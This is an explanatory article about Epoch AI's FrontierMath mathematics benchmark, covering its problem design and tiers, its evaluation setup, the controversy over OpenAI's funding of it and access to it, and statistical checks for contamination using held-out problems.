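# FrontierMath: Epoch AI's research-level mathematics benchmark and the dispute over OpenAI's funding

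## What FrontierMath tests and how it is scored

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred difficult mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI uses to measure the mathematical ability of AI systems. Epoch announced it on 8 November 2024 and keeps nearly all of the problems private. Each problem has one exact answer, which a computer program checks, and a system's score is the percentage of problems it gets right. OpenAI paid for the work, and Epoch tests OpenAI's models alongside those of OpenAI's competitors.

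Epoch AI is a non-profit that began around 2022. Its mission, according to its director in *What is Epoch?* (Epoch AI, 2025), is to improve society's understanding of the trajectory of AI. By 2024 the usual mathematics tests were of little help with that, because the top models scored so high that the results barely distinguished one good model from another. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported scores above 90% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on MATH, a set of school competition problems.

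The high scores were also open to doubt. Both sets had been on the internet for years, so the problems and their answers might have been in the text used to train the models. Researchers call this contamination. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on newly released competitions, confirmed it for the 2024 AIME, an American contest for school students, and cited earlier evidence for GSM8K.

### The rules for a problem

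Epoch therefore commissioned new problems and published very few of them. Each problem had to be original and have an answer that a program could check without human judgement, such as a whole number, a matrix, or a formula that the Python library SymPy can represent. Problems also had to be "guessproof", by which Epoch means that someone has less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer without doing the mathematics. This rules out yes-or-no questions and questions whose answer is probably 0 or 1, so a good deal of interesting mathematics cannot be used in its natural form.

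One of the public samples in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath problems* shows how authors get round this. The solver has to count the sets of four invertible 1000 × 1000 matrices that satisfy a list of equations, treating two sets as the same if a change of coordinates turns one into the other. Nobody could count them directly, but the equations are a disguised description of the ways to rearrange five objects. By a standard theory, every solution is therefore a combination of seven building blocks, of sizes 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. The answer is the number of ways to make a total size of 1000 from these blocks, which a short program can compute as 625,243,878,951. Epoch rates this problem "medium-low".

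More than 60 mathematicians contributed to the original set, including professors, question writers for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO, the main world contest for school students) and winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Other experts then reviewed each problem, checking the answer and difficulty rating and looking for ambiguous wording and shortcuts. Epoch reviewed a random sample a second time and found errors in about 1 problem in 20, which Besiroglu and colleagues considered comparable to the rate in other major machine-learning benchmarks. This was a serious underestimate, as Epoch corrected or removed 42% of the problems in 2026.

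The difficulty rating includes background, creativity and execution. Background is the knowledge a solver needs, from advanced high-school level to research level. Creativity is the number of hours an expert would need to find the key ideas, and execution is the number of hours it would then take to compute the answer. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician on the project, explained these parts in a thread that Second Thoughts' *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back* summarises.

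### Four tiers

Epoch sorts the problems into four tiers. Tiers 1–3 form the base set, which ranges from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones suited to an advanced graduate student, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Tier 4, added later, consists of research-level mathematics. Epoch AI's 2025 *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* still labeled Tier 3 "research level". At that time, Tier 1 made up 20% of the base set, and Tiers 2 and 3 made up 40% each.

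The problem set exists in two versions. Epoch replaced the first (v1) with a corrected one (v2) on 12 June 2026.

| Problem set | Total | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3, v1 | 300 | 10 | 290 |
| Tier 4, v1 | 50 | 2 | 48 |
| Tiers 1–3, v2 | 295 | 10 | 285 |
| Tier 4, v2 | 43 | 2 | 41 |

Unless Epoch states otherwise, its published scores come from the private problems only.

### A Tier 4 problem

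Yang-Hui He (2026), in *Calabi-Yau at 50*, prints one of the two public Tier 4 problems. Its author is the number theorist Ken Ono, then at the University of Virginia. It starts from two functions of a complex number $q$ inside the unit circle:

$$F = 1+\sum_{n\ge 1}\frac{q^{n^2}}{(1+q)^2(1+q^2)^2\cdots(1+q^n)^2}, \qquad G=\prod_{n\ge 1}\frac{(1-q^n)(1-q^{2n-1})}{1+q^n}.$$

$F$ is one of the mock theta functions that Srinivasa Ramanujan discovered in the last year of his life. The solver then has four things to do.

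1. Find the smallest prime $\ell_1$ that meets several conditions from algebraic number theory. One condition involves the class number of the number system that results from adding $\sqrt{-\ell_1}$ to the rational numbers. (The class number measures how badly unique factorisation fails there.) It has to be a prime of at least 5, and this second prime is $\ell_2$.
2. Let $q$ approach a particular point on the unit circle, which depends on the two primes, and find the limit $\alpha$ of $F - G + F/G - G/F$. Both functions grow without bound on the way, yet the whole expression settles down to a finite value.
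3. Find the minimal polynomial $P$ of $\alpha$, the simplest polynomial with rational coefficients that has $\alpha$ as a root. Find also the degree $d$ of its splitting field, the smallest number system that contains all of its roots.
4. Compute $\Omega = (P(\ell_1)+P(\ell_2))^{\ell_2-1}/d$.

The result is a single integer of about seventy digits. Most of the theory is needed in step 2, where the solver must know or work out how mock theta functions behave near such points. The last two steps mainly convert $\alpha$ into an integer, because a grading program can easily compare integers but might not recognise every equivalent way of writing a number like $\alpha$. Yang-Hui He remarks that mathematicians outside the field could not even understand the question.

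### One attempt, step by step

When Epoch gives a model a problem like this one, the standard prompt contains the problem, the type of answer (here an integer) and the rules. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* includes the prompt's full text. The model can reason in writing and run Python code with eight mathematical libraries. Each run can last at most 30 seconds and starts with an empty memory, so the model has to define everything again each time. The prompt also includes advice to plan first, summarise progress now and then, and verify the answer before submitting it.

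Each attempt has a limit of 1,000,000 tokens (the word fragments in which language models process text), which covers everything the model reads and writes. Once the model has used 660,000 tokens, it must submit an answer in its next message. Epoch forces this early submission to give the model the best chance of answering before it reaches the full limit, when the attempt ends. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch raised the limit from 100,000 tokens on 13 November 2025 because models were exceeding it increasingly often.

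To submit, the model writes a Python function named `answer()` that takes no input and returns the answer. For Ono's problem, it could simply return the seventy-digit integer. The function may also do some calculation, again for at most 30 seconds. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong or missing answer earns nothing. The prompt also asks for an explanation, but this doesn't affect the score. Each of the 41 private problems in Tier 4 is worth about 2.4 percentage points, so a lead of one or two problems means little. In Tiers 1–3, each is worth about 0.35 percentage points.

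The standard prompt offers no web search, but Epoch does not consider searching cheating. When it tested GPT-5 Pro and two rival systems by hand through their web apps, all three could search. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that this is acceptable because the problems are not public and looking up mathematical papers is allowed.

Marking only the final answer makes grading easy and objective, but it leaves some uncertainty about what a correct answer shows. Live Science's *Mathematicians devised novel problems to challenge advanced AIs' reasoning skills* quotes the researchers behind the benchmark raising this issue themselves. They described a problem on which a few simple simulations were enough for an accurate guess, though they thought such cases were rare.

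Knowledge of the literature can reduce the ingenuity a model needs to solve a FrontierMath problem. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, a 2025 study that Google commissioned, compared the model's results on each problem with the problem author's ratings, from 1 to 5, of the background, creativity and precision it required. The model did worse on problems that demanded more background (a correlation of −0.22) or more precision (−0.24). For creativity the correlation was only −0.09, which could be chance. Epoch's explanation is that the techniques a problem needs often appear somewhere in the literature, even when the problem's author does not realise it, so a model that knows the literature has less to invent. On this evidence, FrontierMath is a good test of deep knowledge and exact calculation, but it is much less clear how far it tests originality. It does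 not test proof-writing or the choice of worthwhile questions.

### The launch result

In November 2024, Epoch tested six models on FrontierMath, and none solved more than 2% of the problems. The models had a Python environment, but Epoch ran them with different code from its later set-up. Live Science reports scores of 2% for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1% for OpenAI's o1-preview, o1-mini and GPT-4o, and 0% for xAI's Grok-2 Beta. The order means little, since a single lucky problem could change it.

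Epoch also showed some of the research-level problems to Fields medallists. Terence Tao called them "extremely challenging". He thought that in the near term, basically the only way to solve them without a real expert in the area would be to pair a semi-expert, such as a graduate student in a related field, with some combination of a modern AI and algebra software. Timothy Gowers said the ones he had looked at were outside his area and "looked like things I had no idea how to solve", and he placed them at a different level from IMO problems. Both were judging the hard end of the set, so their remarks are a poor guide to the difficulty of Tier 1.

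A competition at MIT in 2025 gave a rougher but more direct measure of human performance. Epoch split about forty strong undergraduates and subject experts into eight teams and gave them 23 problems, four and a half hours and internet access, but no AI tools. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and 35% were solved by at least one team. OpenAI's o4-mini, then the best model on FrontierMath, solved 22%. Epoch estimated the human baseline for the whole benchmark at 30% to 50%, but acknowledged that the figure depends heavily on how one adjusts for the choice of problems and that people would probably do better with more time.

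### How Tier 4 came about

By early 2025 Epoch was collecting harder problems and wrote to mathematicians offering money for suitable ones, but this went slowly at first. The mathematician Aravind Asok (2025) recounts in *Mathematicians interact with AI, July 2025 update* that many had never heard of Epoch and did not find the offer credible, or did not care about the fee. The fee was $7,500 for each problem that o4-mini could not solve, according to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*. The magazine also reports that contributors could discuss the problems only on the messaging app Signal, for fear that a language model might scan e-mail and learn from it.

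To speed things up, Epoch brought thirty mathematicians to Berkeley, California, on 17 and 18 May 2025. It paid their travel and a $1,500 stipend, and expected each to bring a problem based on a technique from their own research. Epoch AI's *2025 FrontierMath Symposium* names five judges, one for each broad field, with Ono responsible for number theory. The written criteria, which Asok reproduces, allowed large integers, symbolic real numbers and tuples of these as answers. If a solution needed heavy computation, the author had to supply scripts that ran in less than an hour in total.

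The participants spent most of the first day testing their draft problems on the models and reading the models' displayed reasoning. Sometimes a model reached the correct answer by solving a much simpler, related problem, and the participant then had to revise the problem to rule out that shortcut. In combinatorics, the models applied standard methods well but got stuck on problems that required several steps and some ingenuity. In geometry, they showed no visual intuition, though one geometer also found it hard to write an interesting problem that fitted the rules.

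Ono told Scientific American that he had watched o4-mini solve, in about ten minutes, a problem he considered suitable for a PhD student. By the end of the weekend, the group had ten problems that the model could not solve. The magazine presented the event as a secret meeting of stunned experts, and Asok objects to much of that account: Epoch had advertised the symposium on social media, the non-disclosure agreement covered only the problems, and the attendees were a narrow group of mathematicians already interested in AI. Ono, the article's main source, was also a freelance consultant for Epoch.

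The finished Tier 4 had 50 problems, and Epoch estimated that some could take an expert weeks. Authors earned the fee only when o4-mini failed, so the set was bound to be hard for the models of that spring. Those models' low first scores on Tier 4 partly reflect this selection.

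## How OpenAI's funding and access came to light

When Epoch announced FrontierMath on 8 November 2024, it did not say who had paid for it. Nat Friedman, a technology investor and former head of GitHub, had funded a pilot, and OpenAI had commissioned the benchmark itself. The announcement by Besiroglu and colleagues emphasised the unpublished problems and the mathematicians who had written them. Readers had no reason to think that an AI company would get a copy of the benchmark.

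Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* (January 2025) says that Epoch asked OpenAI before the benchmark's launch for permission to name the company. OpenAI agreed only shortly before it presented its new model o3 on 20 December 2024. A few hours before the presentation, Epoch posted a fifth version of the FrontierMath paper, which thanked OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark". The acknowledgement, which The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports was in a footnote, did not mention money, ownership or access. OpenAI then announced that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems. No earlier model had solved more than 2%.

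The public dispute began four weeks later, on 18 January 2025, when a contractor on the project who writes as "meemi" posted about the funding on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who work on AI safety. According to meemi, Epoch had not actively told the mathematicians about OpenAI's involvement before or after 20 December. Contributors had signed non-disclosure agreements, and Epoch had told them not to send problems by e-mail or use online editors, to prevent leaks. Most of them, meemi wrote, believed that only Epoch would use their work. The post also included a second-hand claim that OpenAI had the answers and used them for "validation", which can mean checking models during development.

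Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, soon replied in the same discussion. He confirmed that OpenAI had paid and had access to most of the problems and solutions. He apologised, writing "We own this error", and said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Secretly Funded Benchmarking Dataset Linked To o3 Model* quotes his reply at length. By 24 January, Epoch had published its clarification, which set out the main terms of the contract.

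### The contract as Epoch described it

- OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns all of them.
- OpenAI receives every problem statement and every solution, except the solutions to 50 held-out problems.
- Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results.
- Epoch may not share the problems or answers with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.
- Epoch needed OpenAI's permission before it could publicly name OpenAI as the sponsor.

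In practice, OpenAI could run the benchmark whenever it liked, while Google and Anthropic had to wait for Epoch to test their models. The o3 score that OpenAI announced came from a test it ran itself.

Besiroglu also said there was "a verbal agreement that these materials will not be used in model training", as Meyer (2025) reported for Fortune in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*. The clarification does not mention this agreement. Several readers urged Epoch to get it in writing, because that would expose OpenAI to more legal risk if a whistleblower later revealed a breach. One of the contributing mathematicians replied that even a written promise would not be very reassuring, because outsiders would have no obvious way to check it and companies often train on test material without noticing.

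### Where Epoch's statements conflict

Besiroglu's apology and Epoch AI's later clarification seem to differ on what Epoch was free to say. Besiroglu wrote that the contract "specifically prevented us from disclosing information about the funding source" and about OpenAI's access. A few days later, Epoch said the agreement had not prevented it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. These statements can both be true if the contract protected only OpenAI's name. But then the contract does not explain why so many contributors knew nothing, because Epoch could have told all of them that an AI company was paying, and anyone who objected could have asked more questions or left. Besiroglu acknowledged that Epoch had told some mathematicians about funding from an AI lab, without naming it, but had not done so systematically.

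The contract is an even weaker explanation for the delay after 20 December. Epoch then had permission to name OpenAI, but it did not explain the ownership and access terms until January. In a dated summary of the dispute, Effective Altruism Forum member bruce also records the allegation that Epoch still did not contact the contributors during this time. Epoch said in the clarification it was now approaching them individually.

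Epoch's account of the held-out problems also changed. Besiroglu wrote as if Epoch already had a set that OpenAI had not seen and could use it to verify results independently. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, then explained on Reddit that Epoch was still developing the set. In comments that Search Engine Journal reproduces, he promised to test o3 with OpenAI "having zero prior exposure to the holdout problems" and added, "This will be airtight." According to the clarification, however, OpenAI would receive the problem statements but not the solutions. The economist Paul Romer therefore called the held-out set an illusion in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*.

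Epoch added a conflict-of-interest statement to its launch announcement. In that statement, the name of the version that was to include the held-out problems still contains a placeholder, "XX-XX-25". The complete set of 300 problems is dated 28 February 2025, ten weeks after OpenAI announced o3's score. When Besiroglu cited the held-out set as a safeguard, Epoch could not yet have used it to check that score.

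### What the contributors knew

Carina Hong, then a doctoral student in mathematics at Stanford, wrote on X that six mathematicians who had made significant contributions to FrontierMath had told her they did not know OpenAI would have exclusive access. Most were not sure they would have taken part if they had known. Six out of more than 60 contributors is too few to show how common this view was, but the objection is easy to understand. Some contributors worried about the dangers of rapid AI progress and may have thought they were helping to build a warning system. People may also accept a lower fee from a non-profit than from OpenAI.

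The mathematician Lionel Levine, who contributed to the benchmark, wrote that "reading between the lines" it had been clear from the beginning that the project had an industry sponsor, and that OpenAI was an obvious guess. He thought the project did less for safety, relative to what it did for AI capabilities, than his other research. He drafted an e-mail to withdraw but never sent it. In hindsight he was glad he stayed because he had learned from working on something with a direct impact, although he could not tell whether that impact was good or bad.

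Levine's account shows that an attentive contributor could work out roughly who was paying, but this is a weak defense of Epoch. He nearly left after considering what the work might do for AI companies, and contributors who had not guessed that a company was involved could not take that into account.

### Whether the public was misled

FrontierMath was appealing in November 2024 because it seemed to be a neutral test whose problems no AI company had. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, told Fortune that the presentation of o3 had been "manipulative and disgraceful". He wanted OpenAI to disclose its arrangements with Epoch and any direct or indirect use of the material in training. Meyer asked OpenAI whether it had used its access to train o3, but the company had not answered by the time the article appeared on 21 January.

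Epoch argued in its defence that a benchmark of this size needs a great deal of money and that industry sponsorship makes a benchmark more useful to the field. It had approached several possible funders before OpenAI, which also provided technical expertise. Epoch also stressed that it was free to test any model and publish the results. The Decoder concluded that the secrecy did not in itself reduce the benchmark's quality, but that the funding of such an important test should have been fully public from the start.

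This is a reasonable defence of the scores Epoch measures itself, and no evidence has emerged that OpenAI interfered with them. But the score that made headlines in December was OpenAI's own, and Glazer said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested o3 independently. The critics were right that anyone who had known OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the answers would have treated the 25% as a company's claim about its own product.

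### A private yardstick for OpenAI

Even if OpenAI never trained a model on FrontierMath, having a copy could help it build better models. AI researchers often try different methods on many small models, test the results and keep whatever works. They need tests that are neither far too easy nor impossibly hard, and by late 2024 few mathematics tests were still hard enough. If Epoch had kept the problems and tested only finished models, OpenAI would have learned one score per release. With its own copy, OpenAI could test every experimental version. It could also use the solutions to check whether a second model, built to grade reasoning, was grading correctly. The verbal promise not to train on the problems would not rule out these uses.

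In statements that bruce quotes, Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, denied that the benchmark had helped guide the development of o1 or o3. He said that OpenAI downloaded the problems long after it had fixed the training data, and that it looked at o3's results only after it had chosen which version of the model to announce.

The dates make McAleese's denial plausible. Epoch ran its launch tests on a version of the benchmark from 22 October 2024, and OpenAI presented o3 less than two months after that date, which left little time to develop a model around the benchmark. meemi accepted that, if McAleese was right, the rumour about validation had been wrong. But McAleese was speaking for the company under suspicion, and his denial covers only those two models. OpenAI has kept its access and released many more models since, and none of the terms Epoch has described prevents it from using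 the problems to guide their development.

Other people doubted that FrontierMath was worth much to OpenAI as a measure of progress. The company could have hired mathematicians to write similar problems, or set aside some of its own training problems as a test. At the $7,500 per problem that Epoch later offered for Tier 4, the fees for all 50 problems would come to $375,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. Some also thought that better public information about AI progress was worth a slight acceleration of that progress. These are good reasons to think that the deal made little difference to OpenAI's research, but they do not answer the objection of mathematicians who would have refused to work for OpenAI, because the company would then have had to find someone else.

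### What Epoch changed

In the clarification, Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they joined, and to disclose both publicly on its own initiative. The promise was first tested with Tier 4, which OpenAI also commissioned. Epoch announced that commission in January 2025, almost four months before the symposium in Berkeley, so the mathematicians who attended could find out who was paying, although the problems were still confidential.

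Epoch also put permanent notices on its website. The project page credits OpenAI's support, and the Tier 4 results page carries a warning that OpenAI "has exclusive access to a subset of the benchmark". Epoch kept this warning when it moved to v2 in June 2026. The warning does not give the size of the subset or mention the verbal promise about training.

Epoch AI's *Funders* gives a fuller list of Epoch's backers and commits Epoch to disclosing all research sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry. The list includes three payments from OpenAI. One was for developing FrontierMath in 2024 and 2025, one was for an audit of its data in 2026, presumably the review that led to v2, and one relates to FrontierMath: Open Problems, a newer benchmark. Epoch gives amounts for most of its donations but not for its work with companies, so the list does not show how much OpenAI paid. *Funders*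 also discloses that Epoch has taken money from Google DeepMind and xAI, whose models it ranks against OpenAI's, and that it invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares.

The payment from xAI gives some idea of how the new policy works. In July 2025, xAI paid Epoch AI to test Grok 4 and supplied computing credits. Epoch disclosed both on the results page and said that it had not signed a non-disclosure agreement and would publish all results. Grok 4 solved one of the 48 Tier 4 problems, a score of 2%, although technical errors had affected eight of its attempts. Publishing a poor score for a paying customer is better evidence of editorial independence than a promise, though this is only one case.

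### Who pays for the newer benchmarks

Epoch has since used the FrontierMath name for two benchmarks of problems that were unsolved when it selected them. This removes one source of dispute, because there were no answers for a funder to see early.

FrontierMath: Open Problems began as a pilot of 14 problems, with a grant from Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropic organisation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt. Each problem comes with a verifier, a program that checks a proposed solution. The problems are public, but Epoch charges for access to the verifiers and uses the money mainly to pay mathematicians. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Epoch developed this benchmark independently and is its only owner. By the benchmark's full launch in July 2026, only OpenAI had bought access to the verifiers. Epoch does not mention any special access for Schmidt Sciences.

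OpenAI can therefore check its models' attempts privately here too, but its competitors can buy the same access, since Epoch AI has committed to uniform terms and no exclusive deals. If a buyer's model solves a problem, the buyer must tell Epoch and the mathematician who contributed the problem, and all three then share the right to publish the solution.

FrontierMath Erdős followed on 1 September 2026. It consists of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Models must prove or disprove them in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Neither *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) nor Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) names a funder, and Epoch's list of funders has no entry for the benchmark, so the money probably came from general donations. The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic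 funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. In July 2026 it gave Epoch $600,000 for computing, which may have covered some of the more than $220,000 of computation that Epoch's attempts on these problems required.

No funder has private access to the conjectures or the testing software, because both are public, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains. Epoch still needed some cooperation from OpenAI, because one of the five models in the first round of tests was a version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI had not yet released.

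## Whether access inflated OpenAI's scores

OpenAI reported a score of 25.2% for o3 in December 2024, according to The Decoder. Epoch could test the model only after its release the following April. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch published a score of about 10% on 18 April.

OpenAI's and Epoch's scores had already differed for o3-mini, a smaller and cheaper model. When it released o3-mini on 31 January 2025, OpenAI (2025) said that the model solved more than 32% of the problems on the first attempt, using its highest reasoning setting and a Python tool. OpenAI called this figure provisional, and Epoch measured 11%.

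OpenAI had also published lower scores of its own. In a comment on *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, Glazer pointed out that each announcement contained two very different scores, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more. The lower scores roughly match Epoch's. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* therefore concluded that OpenAI had not exactly lied about o3. But OpenAI had given more prominence to the higher score and never fully explained how it was obtained.

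### Possible explanations for the gap

For o3, part of the explanation is that Epoch tested a different model. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs another AI benchmark and had tested o3 before its release, said that OpenAI had tuned the public version for chat and products and gave it less computing power. Dataconomy's *A o3 da OpenAI reivindicou 25, o teste independente diz tente 10* (2025) also quotes Wenda Zhou of OpenAI as saying that the released model was more optimised for real-world use and speed, which could lead to different benchmark results. This explains less about o3-mini, since OpenAI announced the 32% on the day it released the model, though OpenAI may still have tested a stronger internal version.

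OpenAI also let its models reason for longer. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said that o3 had passed 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that it used a lot of computation while answering. Glazer had the written reasoning from o3-mini's high-scoring run and described it as extremely long. The model challenged its own reasoning, caught many of its mistakes and backtracked until it settled on an approach. Epoch, by contrast, limited each attempt to 100,000 tokens until November 2025. OpenAI may also have run each problem many times and submitted the most common answer, though Glazer, who mentioned this possibility, could not confirm it.

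A better scaffold, the software around the model, could have helped too. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system in which several copies of a language model divide up a problem, run code and review one another's work. The underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 19% on Tier 4 by itself, and the full system scored 48% with no limit on tokens. That is about 2.5 times as high, the same ratio as between OpenAI's and Epoch's scores for o3. Google had no access to the problems, so scaffold and computation together can produce a gap this large without contamination.

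OpenAI and Epoch also tested the models on different problems. OpenAI used 180 problems from November 2024, and Epoch used the 290 private problems in the February 2025 version. But this difference cannot explain the whole gap between their scores for o3-mini. OpenAI's 32% is about 58 of the 180 problems. If the later version kept those problems, o3-mini would have scored at least 20% on it (58 of 290), even if it had failed every new one. Epoch has since made ten problems public and left them out of its tests. If o3-mini had solved all ten, the minimum would fall to 17%, still well above Epoch's 11%. For o3, the same calculation gives a minimum of 12% to 16%, which is too close to Epoch's 10% to settle much.

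The remaining possibility is that exposure to the problems inflated the scores. If OpenAI had trained o3-mini on them, the model should have scored higher on Epoch's test as well, because it would keep what it had learned no matter who ran the test. OpenAI had the solutions to most of the problems in Epoch's test, yet o3-mini got only 11%, so the released model had probably not memorised many answers. The long, error-filled reasoning that Glazer read also looks more like solving problems than recalling answers.

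OpenAI's results for o3-mini fit prior exposure to the problems, but they have another possible explanation. OpenAI's score was almost as high on Tier 3 (28%) as on the whole set (32%), whereas Epoch found that the medium setting did much better on Tier 1 than on the harder tiers. Memorised answers would produce a flat pattern like OpenAI's, since a hard answer is as easy to remember as an easy one. Longer reasoning could also produce it by helping most on hard problems.

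o3-mini was also surprisingly poor at other mathematics. An employee of the European AI Office who once won a silver medal at the IMO tried it on problems from a Hungarian school competition. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that it did about as well as the country's best eighth-grader and seemed unable to solve any recent IMO problem. The post attributes the gap between these results and the model's FrontierMath score mainly to the benchmark's format, because problems with a numerical answer tend to reward calculation more than the ideas a proof requires.

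More computation, a better scaffold and, for o3, a different model are therefore enough to explain the gaps, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each contributed. OpenAI could also have tuned its scaffold on the FrontierMath problems, which would produce the same pattern of high scores at OpenAI and low scores at Epoch. There is no direct evidence for or against this.

### How a held-out set tests for contamination

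A better test is to compare the problems whose solutions OpenAI has with problems whose solutions it lacks. Suppose a model scores $s_1$ on the first group and $s_2$ on the second. Then, apart from chance,

$$s_1 - s_2 = b + d,$$

where $b$ is the boost from having seen the solutions and $d$ is the score difference that would exist anyway because one group is easier. If Epoch had drawn the held-out problems at random, $d$ would be zero on average, and a large positive gap would be a sign of contamination.

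Epoch has not said how it chose the holdout problems. In Tiers 1–3 they were probably not a random sample, because Epoch was still preparing them after OpenAI had received much of the benchmark. If these later problems were harder, a lower score on them would look like contamination even for a model that had not trained on any of the benchmark's problems.

According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI has all 290 private problem statements in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237. Epoch holds out the other 53 solutions, though it originally announced 50 and does not explain the small difference. In Tier 4, OpenAI has the statements and solutions of 28 of the 48 private problems, and Epoch holds out both for the other 20.

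### Could OpenAI solve the held-out problems itself?

Romer dismissed the held-out set in Tiers 1–3 because OpenAI, which has the problem statements, could pay mathematicians to solve them or pay the original authors for their solutions. He also rejected Glazer's view that OpenAI had no incentive to lie about its scores, arguing that a technology company can gain from a lie that is believed just long enough for the company to win a market.

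The objection is correct about deliberate cheating, which the held-out set in Tiers 1–3 is poorly suited to detect. If OpenAI had obtained its own solutions and trained on them, its models would do equally well on both groups of problems. But this would require a deliberate scheme, probably involving outside mathematicians who might talk. Contamination can also happen by accident, for instance if a file of solutions ends up in the training data. That file would not contain the held-out solutions, so comparing the two groups is a reasonable check for carelessness.

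Romer's argument does not work for the 20 held-out problems in Tier 4, because OpenAI cannot hire anyone to solve problems it has never received. However, Epoch has to send the problems to the developer's servers to test a model, and it ran GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro on the ordinary ChatGPT website, so OpenAI could in principle recover the statements from its logs. One participant in the discussion under meemi's post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, thought this somewhat unlikely because of the company's privacy rules and the risk of a whistleblower. Epoch tested DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model that anyone can host, through the hosting company Fireworks "for data security", but it cannot do the same with OpenAI's closed models.

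### The held-out results

Epoch has published a breakdown for three OpenAI models. The counts for GPT-5.4 Pro below follow from Epoch's percentages. The last column gives the probability, by Fisher's exact test, of a split at least this uneven if access made no difference and the two groups of problems were equally hard.

| Model | Tier | Solved, OpenAI has the solution | Solved, held out | Probability |
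|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (two runs combined) | 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1–3 | 123 of 237 (52%) | 22 of 53 (42%) | 0.22 |

In Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems that OpenAI had never received. After the GPT-5.2 Pro run in January 2026, Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* concluded that there was "no evidence of over-fitting". That is true, but the result doesn't rule out a benefit from access. Seeing the solutions should not make a model worse, so the gap must come from chance or from easier held-out problems. If those 20 problems are easier, the difference in difficulty could hide a real boost on the other 28. The three models also don't provide three independent confirmations, because they attempted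 the same problems and solved many of the same ones.

In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro did 10 points better where OpenAI had the solutions, which is the direction that contamination would produce. Epoch described the differences in both sets as not statistically significant. The reason is partly that the held-out groups are small. The typical size of a chance gap, its standard error, is

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)},$$

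where $p$ is the share of all problems that the model solved and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of the two groups. For GPT-5.4 Pro this comes to 7.6 points in Tiers 1–3 and 14.2 points in Tier 4. By the usual standard, a gap has to be about twice as large as this before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, which means roughly 15 points in Tiers 1–3 and 28 in Tier 4. (The 30-point gap in Tier 4 just passes that mark, but the formula is only approximate for such small groups, and the exact test puts it just short of significance.)

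Even a real boost of 15 points in Tiers 1–3 or 28 in Tier 4 would go undetected about half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the boost would have to be about 21 points in Tiers 1–3 or 40 in Tier 4. These tests could therefore detect a model that had memorised most of the solutions, but would probably miss one that had memorised a few.

The 10-point gap would matter if it were real, because without it GPT-5.4 Pro's score on Tiers 1–3 would fall from 50% to about 42%, its score on the held-out problems. But the data are compatible with anything from a 4-point disadvantage to a 25-point advantage on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has.

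Epoch could learn more from results it already has. Models from Google and Anthropic attempted the same problems, and their developers had none of the solutions. If those models also did 10 points worse on the held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, the held-out problems must be harder. If they did equally well on the held-out problems and the rest, the suspicion about OpenAI would grow. Epoch's posts on these results give the breakdown only for OpenAI's models.

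Epoch AI has not published a breakdown for any model after GPT-5.4 Pro, or a count of the v2 problems that OpenAI has. The comparison is also no longer useful for the best models. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports 98% on Tier 4, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems, and one failure is too few to show a meaningful gap between two groups of problems.

Epoch removed seven problems from Tier 4 in June 2026, so at least 13 of the 20 held-out ones must remain. GPT-6 Astra failed only one problem overall, so it must have solved at least 12 of them. The model therefore did not need OpenAI's copies of the solutions to score this high, unless Epoch gave OpenAI more of the problems during the revision, which it has not reported doing.

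### Developers without access

OpenAI's competitors had neither the private problems nor the solutions, yet their models stayed close behind. On Tier 4, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved one fewer problem than GPT-5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro then scored 19%, matching the record that GPT-5.2 Pro broke in January 2026, even though Epoch AI marked three of the model's 48 attempts wrong because of technical errors.

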